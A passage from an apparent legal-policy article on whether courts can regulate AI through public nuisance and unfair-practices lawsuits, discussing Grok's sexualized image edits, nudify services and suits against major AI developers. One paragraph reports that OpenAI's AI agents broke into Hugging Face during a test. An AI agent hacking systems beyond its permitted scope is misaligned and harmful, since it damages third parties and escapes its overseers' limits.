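However, the user may be committing the crime, rather than the company. Shooting somebody is also a crime, but the Illinois Supreme Court refused to let Chicago sue gun makers over shootings. Laws against CSAM prohibit making or keeping it, but they do not set how many abusive requests an image generator may fail to block or how much a company should pay for school counselors, so a judge would still have to decide both.

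The charge that courts are acting as regulators is weakest against an order closing a nudify service whose business is making such pictures. Courts have long closed houses of prostitution as public nuisances, and in 1957 New Mexico's Supreme Court upheld, at least in part, an injunction against one. Biedscheid compared Meta to a physical business that can be liable for repeated crimes on its premises. A general image generator falls between a nudify service and the gun makers, because its provider runs the machine that makes the pictures but most of them are lawful.

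Most of the pictures that made Grok notorious showed adults in bikinis or underwear, and many of them broke no criminal law. The Take It Down Act covers intimate images, which exclude most swimwear pictures. A judge who treated bikini edits as a public nuisance and ordered Grok to refuse them all would therefore be setting a rule that Congress had not set, and Gifford's complaint would be fair. An order would be easier to defend if it set a strict limit on how often Grok could produce sexual images of children and fake nudes, and left the milder pictures to legislatures or to laws against false promises about safeguards.

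Two other suits from November 2026 ask courts to regulate AI more broadly. In one, California sued OpenAI after the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, alleging that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times. Hacking is a crime when a person does it, so, as in the case against Grok's provider, a court would have to decide what precautions the developer owed.

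Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXSI to block further development of the most advanced AI models. Claims Journal reported that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices. Merrill's objection to public nuisance claims still applies, since "unfair" gives a company little more guidance than "unreasonable". No legislature has banned the development of such models, so a judge who granted the request would have to decide alone when it could resume. The order would also bind only those five companies.
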